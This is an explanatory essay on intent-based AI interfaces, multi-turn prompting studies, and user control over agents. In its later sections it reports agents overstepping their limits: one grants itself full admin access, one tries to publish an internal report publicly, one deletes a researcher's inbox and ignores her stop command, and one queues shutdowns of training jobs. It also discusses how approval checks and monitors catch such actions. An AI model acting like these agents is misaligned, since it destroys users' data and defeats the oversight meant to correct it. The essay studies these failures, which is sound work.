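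Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997), in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, tried to loosen this restriction. They pointed out that existing agents, including the softbot, relied on hand-coded interfaces to websites and other services. Their price-comparison agent, ShopBot, could learn to use an unfamiliar online store given the address of its home page. It looked for a search form, then searched for several popular products and for nonsense names that no store would stock. It compared the resulting pages to identify what a failed search looked like and how the store laid out its listings.

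After that, ShopBot could quickly search more than a dozen software and music sellers. But it still needed a description of each kind of product, with examples to search for and rules for filling in the forms. The average user couldn't write one, and even an expert would probably have to study the stores first.

Generative models remove much of this restriction. Nielsen could ask for a picture combining cowboys, space suits and moons without anyone having to write a description of them first, and people can use the same chatbot for tax questions and poems. This complicates the trade-off that Hutchins and colleagues described, in which an interface language becomes less general as it gets closer to one kind of task, because a written prompt can be close to how users describe their tasks in many fields.

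Etzioni and Weld could guarantee that the softbot's type of planner would find a plan if one existed, and that any plan it produced would achieve the goal, as long as certain explicit assumptions held. Those guarantees depended on the hand-written descriptions. A generative model can attempt tasks that nobody has described in this way, but without those guarantees.

### The return of the overnight job

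Long agent runs suggest a different objection, that the newest way of using computers looks a lot like batch processing, the oldest. In *Slow AI*, Nielsen (2025) recalls his own experience of batch processing in the 1970s as highly unpleasant. Turn-taking needs responses within about ten seconds, but by October 2025 research and video tools often took ten minutes or more. He cites a report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked on some tasks for up to 30 hours, though he considered two hours a more usual limit.

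The resemblance is real. Nielsen also reports that when he returns to a finished research task after a day of other work, he sometimes has trouble remembering why he asked for it.

If an agent run is just another batch job, generative AI has returned to Nielsen's first paradigm instead of introducing a third. But his scheme combines the question of who chooses the steps with the separate question of how long the user waits before seeing a result.

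| | Result after each short turn | Result after the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| **The user chooses the steps** | Command-based interaction | Batch processing |
| **The computer chooses the steps** | A database query, a chatbot reply | A long agent run |

Long agent runs resemble batch processing in their timing but differ from it in who plans the work.

Nielsen notes that batch processing was often predictable because the instructions were explicit, and that agents are inherently less predictable. If a deck of punched cards was faulty, the user could usually see that something was wrong, but an agent that misunderstands a request may work for hours and return a polished answer to a different question. Unlike a batch system, however, an agent can ask clarifying questions before it starts. Nielsen says that the questions from OpenAI's Deep Research have saved him many times.

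### New in kind or new in scope

People could already state a result and leave the steps to the computer before 2023, so Nielsen's headline is too strong. But chatbots greatly expanded who could do this and what they could ask for. Chamberlin and Boyce hoped that accountants and urban planners would write their own queries, but most SQL users are professional programmers. A chatbot user doesn't have to learn a query language or stick to subjects that someone has put into tables.

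The best candidate for something new in kind is how generative models fill in the parts of a goal that users leave out. Earlier systems also had to interpret incomplete requests, but they followed rules that someone had written and could look up. A generative model uses patterns learned from data, which even its developers can't fully list. People have always worked without such a list when delegating to other people, such as an illustrator asked to draw a cowboy, but doing so is much newer as an ordinary way of using a computer.

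## The gulf of execution: what becomes easier to say and what stays hard

Suppose an office manager wants to rename 400 photos by date. In an ordinary file manager, she clicks on each name and types a new one. With an agent that can change files, she can write, "Rename every photo in this folder by date, and number the ones from the same day."

Direct manipulation handles this kind of job badly, as Hutchins and colleagues conceded, because "every photo" refers to a whole set of objects and "date" is a variable with a different value for each file. Some groups are also easy to describe but impossible to point at, such as all invoices more than a month late, except those from customers who have called to explain.

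In 1985 the remedy was a script, which somebody had to program. A language model can now write the script from a description, so people who can't program can do things that used to require a programmer. This is the best argument for outcome specification, but it doesn't apply to every task. Dragging one photo into a folder is still quicker than writing a sentence about it.

### Closeness and generality

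Hutchins and colleagues use Unix and the programming language Lisp to illustrate the trade-off between fitting one kind of task closely and being general. Both started with a small set of general operations, and people kept adding specialized ones until even experts didn't know everything the systems contained. Human intentions are so varied that a language that closely matched all of them would need an enormous vocabulary.

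Everyday language already has that vocabulary, and people know the parts they need before they touch a computer. A knitter can ask a language model to adapt a pattern for thicker yarn, and a landlord can ask it to explain a clause about deposits. Neither has to learn the other's terms or read a manual. Language models appear to escape the trade-off in this way.

This has drawbacks. An operation in Lisp has a definition and does the same thing each time. "Shorten this a little" has no such definition, so a model may remove one sentence or half the page. Users can prevent this by asking the model to cut 50 words, but then they have to supply the precision that the programming language used to provide. Menus also show users which commands exist, while an empty text box doesn't show what the model can do well.

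Hutchins and colleagues also warned against equating directness with ease of use. When users no longer notice the interface, they still have to deal with whatever is difficult about the task itself. They may then complain that the system is hard to use when they actually don't know enough about the task to form an intention. For example, someone who has never given a speech may find it hard to ask for one, however well the model handles English.

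### The gulf of envisioning

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) builds a theory around this difficulty. It points out that most interface research took the user's intention as given and started with how the user carries it out. That was reasonable for a button that makes text bold, but with a language model the intention is most of what the user contributes.

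They compare interfaces along three dimensions:

- **Intent specificity** is how much detail and structure the user's input contains. A calculator needs an exact sum, but a chatbot accepts anything from a vague wish to a page of instructions.
- **Functional flexibility** is the range of things the system can do. A calculator has a fixed set of functions, while a chatbot can attempt a task that nobody designed it for, such as rewriting the installation instructions for an appliance so that a five-year-old can follow them.
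- **Output determinacy** is how far the input settles the output. A calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, but a chatbot can produce many different replies to the same prompt.

"Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning" argues that a language model relieves the user of two of Norman's seven stages, specifying the actions and executing them. This narrows the gulf of execution, although the gulf of evaluation may widen because the output is less predictable. The user still has to get from a goal to a prompt, a distance the paper calls the gulf of envisioning.

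People form intentions by combining what they know about the task with what they know about the tool. In one of the paper's examples, someone writing a Wikipedia article on chocolate plans a long heading about the ethical and environmental effects of cacao farming. Before typing it, the writer imagines how it will look on the page, decides it is too long and thinks of a shorter one. The writer can do this because word processors handle headings predictably. Most people are much worse at predicting what a language model will do, and when they use one, they may also skip the thinking they would have done in writing the article themselves.

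Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf of envisioning into three gaps.

The **capability gap** is the difficulty of forming an intention that the model can carry out. Someone who asks for a one-page summary of a two-page text hasn't said which points matter most and which details can go. A person writing the summary would make these choices as they wrote, often without noticing. Doing a task reminds people of its steps, so it is surprisingly hard to tell someone how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.

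The **instruction gap** is the difficulty of wording an intention so that it produces the right result. A user may know exactly how a speech should sound, but not whether to call it "punchy" or "lively", or whether telling the model to act as a master of ceremonies would help. The paper claims that slight changes in wording can lead to very different outputs.

The **intentionality gap** is the difficulty of knowing what to expect from the output. People who do a task themselves develop a sense of what a good result looks like. Someone who goes straight from a goal to a finished text lacks that sense, so they struggle to say whether the model could do better, or how. This differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation, where a poor display might leave the user unsure what happened, because a user can understand every word of a speech and still not know whether it is the one they wanted.

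### A toast for Taylor

The paper's main example is someone who needs a toast for a friend called Taylor. On the direct path, the user types "Write a toast for Taylor" and sends it. The prompt leaves out whether Taylor is retiring, getting married or turning 40, and whether the speaker is a friend or a boss, so the model has to guess or write something that would suit anybody. The user's main work is then to read the result and decide what is wrong with it.

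On the envisioned path, the user first plans the toast as if they were going to write it themselves. The user is Taylor's best friend, and the occasion is a retirement party. The toast should be warm, include something funny, last about five minutes, and end by wishing Taylor well on the golf course. The user puts all of this in the prompt. While imagining the party, they might also realize that the guests will be standing with full glasses, and that five minutes is rather long.

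The second user will probably get a better first draft, and will find it easier to judge. If the draft runs to ten minutes and never mentions golf, they know what to fix. The first user might think the same draft was fine, because they had never considered length or golf.

But planning takes effort, so the direct path is often sensible. A generic toast may be good enough for a colleague the user hardly knows. Users can also start with a short prompt and improve the result over several turns. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that each draft takes time to read, and that people tend to become attached to the first solution they see, so they may keep polishing a mediocre toast when they should have asked for a different one.

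They cite an early study in support of planning, in which artists made still-life drawings. Those who spent time handling and rearranging the objects produced drawings that experts considered more original, and they had more professional success years later. This fits the theory, but the more curious artists may also have been the better ones. The artists also did the drawing themselves, so the study provides little evidence about asking a machine for a drawing.

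*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* is a theory paper that draws on cognitive science, earlier studies of prompting, and an analysis of the features of existing tools, including ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor. It doesn't measure how often each gap occurs or how much trouble it causes. Separating the gaps in an experiment would also be hard, because a researcher would have to know what the user had in mind before typing. If the toast leaves out golf, the user may never have thought of it, may have thought of it but assumed the model would find something suitable, or may have written "mention hobbies" and got a line about gardening.

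### The articulation barrier

Willison (2024), in *The Articulation Barrier*, quotes Nielsen as writing that systems like ChatGPT require users to be articulate in prose, "which is a challenge for half of the population in rich countries". Nielsen repeated the figure in 2026, arguing that about half the people in countries such as the United States and Germany have low literacy, and that writing a new description is harder than reading an existing text.

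The best available check on the number is the Survey of Adult Skills by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Its latest round, in 2022 and 2023, tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The OECD defines low literacy as a score at Level 1 or below. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that almost one in three adults scored that low in either literacy or numeracy. LoveReading's *OECD report confirms that adult literacy in England has declined*, an article on a website about books, puts the share for literacy alone at 26% on average and 18% in England.

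About a quarter of adults have low literacy by the OECD's definition, not half. The United States probably doesn't differ much, since its average literacy score was 258 points, compared with 260 across all participating OECD countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

Nielsen's figure is more plausible if the threshold is raised to Level 3, where people can interpret and combine information from long or complex texts. The OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* reports that, on average, 60% of adults with a college-level education reach Level 3, compared with only 12% of those who didn't finish upper secondary school. If people with a middling education lie somewhere between, at least 40% of all adults are below Level 3, and the share could easily be half. But someone below Level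 3 can still read a short, clear text without trouble, so "low literacy" is a misleading name for this larger group.

A bigger problem is that the survey measures reading and didn't ask anyone to write a prompt. In slides on the results, Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, defines literacy as the ability to access, understand, evaluate and reflect on written texts. Nielsen may be right that writing is harder than reading, in which case more people would struggle with prompts than with the reading test. But a prompt doesn't have to be good prose. "toast for taylor retiring likes golf make it funny" gives the model most of what it needs. The reading scores therefore don't show how many people can't write a useful prompt, so Nielsen's "half" is still a guess.

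People can also get around the barrier without writing better. Newer models may need less careful wording. People can speak instead of typing, or paste in a toast they once liked and ask for something similar. Nielsen recommends voice input, camera images, and galleries where users can pick a style, which is easier than describing one. He also wants systems to remember preferences so that users don't have to explain them again in every session. These are reasonable ideas, but he offers them as proposals, not tested solutions.

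Voice input helps people who find writing difficult, but not people who haven't decided what they want to say. The request "write a toast for Taylor" leaves out the same details whether it is spoken or typed. Good writers also run into Nielsen's barrier when what they want is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of a chair back, which a rough sketch conveys better than a description.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

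Users who haven't planned everything in advance often supply details as they go. Nielsen counted this as a strength of command-based interaction, and chatbots seem to make it even easier. But experiments since 2025 have found that models do much worse when information arrives over several messages than when the same information arrives in one.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and cut each one into pieces they call shards. The first shard gives the general request, and each of the others adds one detail. One of their examples is a school arithmetic problem about a boy called Jay who is getting ready for a snowball fight:

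1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready.
2. He is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two snowballs melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, the natural answer is three hours. The fifth message changes the correct answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and the pile grows by only 12. A model given the whole problem at once can account for the melting from the start, but one that has already explained why the answer is three hours has to discard that reasoning.

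Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the shards and revealed at most one in each message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation and rewording it to sound natural. The model under test could answer, ask a question or respond in some other way, and it received no notice that more details were coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the simulated user ran out of shards. A model could therefore make several attempts, and only one had to be correct.

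The researchers compared this with giving the model all the information at once, either as the original instruction or as a bulleted list of the shards. They used the list to check whether splitting the instruction had lost or distorted anything. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each test ten times, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The scores (out of 100) for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment, show the pattern.

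| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one list | One shard at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captioning tables of data | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Solving arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarizing documents with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

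Every model did worse on every task when the shards came one at a time, scoring on average 39% lower than with the original instruction. Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones, and the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the rest.

When the request was reworded as a rather clumsy bulleted list, models kept about 95% of their original score on average, although three smaller models lost somewhat more. Spreading the request over several messages did much more harm. The list result is some evidence against a large instruction gap, at least for capable models and tasks with checkable answers. Exact wording may well matter more for the tone of a toast than for a database query.

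### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues also measured how much a model's scores varied when they ran the same test ten times. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile score, roughly the model's score on a good run, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. If a model's summaries of the same documents score 80 on a good run and 70 on a bad one, its aptitude is 80 and its unreliability is 10. If splitting up the request changes those scores to 75 and 25, aptitude falls only slightly, to 75, but unreliability rises to 50.

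The results were close to this, with aptitude falling by an average of 16% and unreliability rising by 112% compared with the original instructions. The models could often still do the task, but users could be much less sure that they would do it on any given attempt.

When the researchers set temperature, which controls the deliberate randomness in a model's replies, to zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. In the split conversations, about 30 points remained even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero, so much of the variation there didn't come from that randomness.

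The researchers suggest several causes. Models propose full solutions too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They rely too much on those first attempts and pay less attention to details from the middle of the conversation. Long replies seem to make the problem worse because they contain more assumptions, which the model can later confuse with what the user asked for. Subramonyam and colleagues worried that people would get stuck on the first draft, and models seem to get stuck on it too.

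Repeating the information helps only partly. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instructions and 59.1 with the split ones. The score rose to 76.6 when the simulated user restated everything in a final message, and to 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier details in every message. Both were still well below the 90.9 it scored when given the same list at the start of a fresh conversation.

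Making a user reveal only one fact at a time might be an unfair test, so the researchers split 31 of the instructions into two to eight shards. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with as few as two shards. A user who forgets one detail and adds it in the next message may run into the same problem.

The harder objection concerns the simulated users. *Repair as Representational Work* points out that such tests hold the user constant, so they can't show what people do when a model starts to go wrong. A real person who reads "three hours" might notice that the model has ignored the melting snow and say so. Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem, because their simulated users always supply everything the model needs and rarely go off topic. Both points are reasonable, since real users are messier than simulated ones but also better at noticing mistakes.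 The tests also leave out people who discover what they want along the way and may change their minds, because the simulated users have complete requirements from the start and only reveal them gradually.

### Results on newer models

Laban later repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%. Laban expects larger losses when users change their minds mid-conversation.

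Li, Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 627 instructions and five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026). When the information came in pieces, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. These are points, not percentages of the original score, so they don't compare directly with the 39% and 33% above.

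Both studies tested GPT-4o, which gives a rough idea of how much the set-up matters. It lost about 28 points on average in the 2025 experiment but 19 in this one, where the researchers set the temperature to zero and scored only the last answer. Comparing models within the same study is safer. In this one, GPT-5.6 Luna lost almost a third less than GPT-4o, which is a real improvement, though its loss was still substantial. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions and still lost more than Luna, so a model's score on ordinary tests doesn't show how well it will handle a request given in pieces.

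Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the problem. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last one again. If wrong early answers were the main cause, removing them should have fixed most of the problem.

Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, a small part of the loss, but that average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software tools but fell by 13 points on programming tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers sometimes got a different outcome when they repeated an edit. Early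 mistakes do seem to mislead models, but earlier replies can also contain work that the model needs.

The same weakness appears outside these six tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found it in question answering, both with and without document search. Splitting a question also changed which documents the search found, sometimes for the worse. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions and follow-up questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This study is more realistic but harder to interpret, because the follow-up questions may have been more difficult.

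Training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) taught models to wait until the last message to answer, and then to respond as they would to a complete request. It reports that this training raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. The tests used only about 100 instructions per task, and in a real conversation nothing signals which detail is the last. Still, an improvement this large suggests that much of the loss comes from how developers train models to converse, and that they could fix it.

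In the meantime, according to The Decoder, Laban's team recommends that when a conversation goes wrong, the user ask the model to summarize all the requests so far, then paste the summary into a new chat. Someone who began with "Write a toast for Taylor" and later mentioned the retirement, the golf and the five minutes can use the summary as the full prompt they couldn't have written at the start.

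## Control over how the goal is met

A passenger who asks a taxi driver to go to the central station has specified an outcome and left the route to the driver. The passenger may not know which streets the driver will take, but can still say "turn left here" or get out at the next corner. Control is similarly the user's power to decide how the work proceeds and to interrupt, redirect or reverse it.

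Predictability is the ability to foresee what the system will do with a request. A bus passenger can predict the route better than a taxi passenger can, because a map at the stop shows it. But the bus passenger has less control, because the driver won't change the route on request. Verifiability is the ability to check, with reasonable effort, whether the result meets the goal and whether the system reached it in an acceptable way. A taxi passenger can recognize the station without having chosen the route, but can less easily tell whether the driver took a detour to raise the fare.

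### Four parts of control

Control can mean choosing the method, intervening during the work, undoing it afterwards, or limiting what the system may access or change. Someone who deletes duplicates from a folder of 2,000 photos by hand has all four kinds of control, but may have only some of them when asking an agent to do it.

| Part of control | Deleting by hand | Asking an agent |
|---|---|---|
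| Choosing the means | The user decides which copy of each photo to keep | The agent decides, unless the request includes a rule |
| Intervening | The user stops clicking | The user has to notice the problem, and the stop command has to work |
| Reversing | The user takes the photo back out of the trash | This works only if the agent used the trash or made a backup |
| Limiting | Nothing happens to a photo the user leaves alone | The agent can change whatever its permissions allow |

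With an agent, each part has to be arranged separately, though one can partly make up for another. A user who lets the agent choose which photos to keep takes little risk if it works on a copy of the folder. Detailed instructions help much less if the agent misreads them and permanently deletes the originals. Nielsen's delegation boundary covers the last part and some of the first, since it limits both what the system may do and what it may decide.

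Users seem to care about these differences. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which used interviews and a survey, software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the rules allowed it. How closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, their trust in the agent, how much time they had, and how tired they were.

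### The 1997 debate

Long before language models, researchers were arguing about how much control users should give up. Shneiderman and Maes debated the question at two conferences, in January and March 1997 (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation. Pattie Maes directed a group at the MIT Media Laboratory that built software agents, programs that learn a user's interests and act on the user's behalf.

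Shneiderman wanted interfaces that people could understand, predict and control, so that they would be willing to take responsibility for their actions. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, with each person's age on one axis and the number of days until a decision about their treatment on the other. The rules allowed 25 days, and viewers could see that many cases had taken much longer. Some odd lines looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed a group of young people from one county who had all come in on the same day on drug charges. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display.

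Shneiderman also doubted that a computer could easily work out what users want from a vague statement of their goals. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he proposed giving people better tools for stating their intentions themselves. One of his models was the car radio, where the driver tunes to a station and holds down a button to store it. The driver is doing a small piece of programming, but knows exactly what the button will do. He complained that promoters of agents usually avoided the question of who was responsible when something went wrong, and that their designs rarely let users monitor the agent.

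Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. During their debate, a colleague took pictures with it, and nearly all of them came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the stage. Shneiderman thought he was partly to blame because he hadn't explained the camera, and that the colleague might be too. He thought the manufacturer might also share the blame for not showing what the camera had focused on.

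Maes argued that computing had outgrown the idea of doing everything by hand. Twenty years earlier, users knew where every file was because they had put it there. By 1997 the screen gave access to a huge, constantly changing network that nobody had organized. The typical user had less training than before and a growing number of things to keep track of. She thought people with too much to do eventually have to delegate, as professors delegate to their students.

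One of her group's agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A student with a U2 album to sell could tell the agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only near the end of a two-month period. The student left the haggling to the agent but kept control of the price range and the deadline.

Maes agreed that people give up some control when they use agents, but not all of it. She compared using an agent to taking her car to a mechanic. She didn't know exactly how the mechanic would fix the car and didn't mind, as long as the result was more or less satisfactory and saved her a lot of time. Even if the car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she wouldn't want to repair it herself. This is a good reply to Shneiderman, because a better interface can't help someone who doesn't want to do the job.

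### Where they really differed

Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the billing of their debate suggested. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) includes a position statement from each, and Maes's says that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage, though, she called the two approaches complementary and said that agents needed good interfaces and that users must be able to bypass the agents. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and accepted adaptive software below the surface, as in a car whose engine adjusts to the temperature while the driver still just steps on the gas.

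Maes and Shneiderman still disagreed about who should take the initiative. Maes wanted software that would suggest a film the user hadn't thought to ask about, whereas Shneiderman wanted users to start each action. Maes thought much of the disagreement came from the different problems they worked on. He designed for professionals with well-organized data, and she designed for people who spent a couple of hours a week on the web.

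They also disagreed about responsibility. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she didn't see why agents posed a special problem, since they were just software that someone had chosen to run. Shneiderman thought people could take responsibility only if they understood and controlled what was happening. In the U2 album sale, Maes's view works well if the dispute is about price, because the seller agreed to any price from $9 up. But suppose the agent had told a buyer that a scratched disc was in perfect condition. The seller chose to use the agent and would benefit from the lie, but never asked for it and had no chance to stop it.

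Maes's relaxed attitude to control also depended on her working on applications where mistakes did little harm. She chose these because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. If an agent recommends the wrong web page, the user loses a few seconds. People now let agents delete files, send messages and spend money, so her argument doesn't necessarily apply to those uses.

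### Whether delegation reduces control

Delegating a task to an agent reduces people's control over the steps only if they could have done the task themselves. Suppose a lawyer wants a program that goes through a folder of contracts and flags missing clauses, but she can't write one. With an agent, she gets the program, decides which clauses matter and can ask for changes. She gains control over the outcome without giving up any control she had before.

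Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides some support for this. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read the transcripts and listed the important decisions in each session. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

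People outside software did nearly as well as those in software-related jobs. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software-related jobs and 29% of those by people in other occupations ended in "verified success", meaning that the transcript contained hard evidence such as passing tests. Under a looser standard that included partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%.

Knowledge of the subject made more difference. Users whom the model rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Experts also handed over more work at once. A typical prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, while a novice's led to about five. People can therefore leave more of the steps to an agent and still be more likely to get what they want.

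The figures have several weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product, and it judged success from transcripts without knowing whether anyone later used the code. The same kind of model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well might make the user look more expert. Anthropic also counted "which approach to take" as planning. Many people consider that choice part of the "how", so the 70% doesn't mean that users decided only on outcomes.

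A more serious objection is that users have preferences about the means that they never state, and someone else then decides for them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two examples from inside the company. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, which would have let the person read the bills but also do almost anything else. In the other, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

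An automated check blocked both actions. The people who made these requests probably hadn't thought to write "and don't make the report public", because a human colleague would have known not to. Maes could leave the details to her mechanic for a similar reason. Customers and mechanics share many assumptions about what a repair involves, and the law and the garage's reputation help enforce them. When users leave details to a model, they rely on habits it acquired in training, so the developer has had some influence over how those details are decided.

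Users often care about the means once they see them. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but meticulously corrects the agent's work. This type was the most common even in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept.

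Delegation can therefore give a person more control over the outcome but less over the means. The lawyer benefits if she gets a working program and doesn't mind how it works. But if the program sends her clients' contracts to an outside service for analysis, the agent has made a decision she would have wanted to make herself.

### Supervising and taking over

A person who delegates a long task might still catch such decisions by watching the agent. Engineers call this supervisory control. An automatic system does the detailed work, and the supervisor steps in when necessary. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems in 1997, Shneiderman pointed to research on supervisory control by Tom Sheridan and others. He said it works best when people can clearly predict what their actions will do, and that otherwise they tend to switch off the automatic system in an emergency,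 even though it might have helped.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why supervision is much harder than it looks. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist who studied industrial plants where computers ran much of the chemical or other processing. Designers often automated a process because they considered the human operator unreliable. But they still relied on the operator to do whatever they couldn't automate, watch the computer, and take over if it failed.

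Watching is difficult because people can't pay attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. According to the studies she cites, even highly motivated people can do this for only about half an hour. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is difficult because the operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been watching has to act without that knowledge, and perhaps with skills that have faded from lack of use. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job is harder than normal. As Bainbridge puts it, automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control of the process can do.

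Even an operator who never got bored couldn't check each decision as the computer made it, because the plant uses the computer to decide faster than a person could and to take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. If the operator has to follow the details, Bainbridge says, the computer must work by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even when this is less efficient.

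This applies to agents too. Someone who checks on an agent after 80 steps has to find out what it has done before they can sensibly redirect it. Users are also less likely than plant operators to be watching, because many delegate so that they can do something else. By the time they look, being able to intervene may not help much.

Users can often pause an agent safely, unlike an aircraft or some chemical plants. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. An agent that is writing a report can wait an hour for the user to catch up, and if the report is bad, the user can throw it away. But the user can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

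### An agent that didn't stop

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a case in which intervention failed. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

She had tried to keep two parts of control by asking to approve the steps in advance and then trying to interrupt them. Both depended on the agent doing what she wrote. As Yan points out, an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily a limit that anything enforces, and once an agent is running, the user may intervene too late. If the researcher had given the agent permission to read messages but not delete them, it couldn't have deleted her email however it interpreted her instruction. Etzioni and Weld had much the same worry about their softbot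 and irreplaceable files.

Anthropic reports a near miss on a larger scale. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check separate from Claude flagged the commands before they ran.

These cases don't show how common such failures are. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It looked for harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database. It found them in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those where an automated check approved them. The rates for all sessions are presumably much lower. The two rates are also hard to compare,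 because people may choose different approval settings for different kinds of work.

### How often people step in

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most individual commands are probably routine and safe, which would partly explain the high approval rate. The difference also fits Bainbridge's argument that people can judge a computer's decisions at a general level better than they can check each one.

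To test whether people were reading the permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

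The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to make automated review the default, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. Even so, a refusal rate this low suggests that approving each step often gives users little real control over how the goal is met.

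People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures showing that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Users also interrupt the agent more often over that period, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. Some may also be tired of clicking "approve", and the figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

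Baumann and colleagues found similar interruption rates in their own data, where users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns. Users much more often let the agent finish and then objected, after about 46% of turns. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Interruptions were rare partly because half of the turns lasted no more than about 20 seconds, which left users little time to interrupt.

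Programmers, then, mostly exercise control after the agent has acted. This works fairly well for code, because they can throw away what they don't want before it becomes part of the project. In the same data, only 59% of the code agents produced ended up in the users' saved versions. The sample was open-source developers who agreed to have their sessions recorded, and a language model decided what counted as an objection, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

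Yan's study is more useful for everyday tasks. In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent for a day that included a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40% of the unrequested ones.

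| Unrequested action | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
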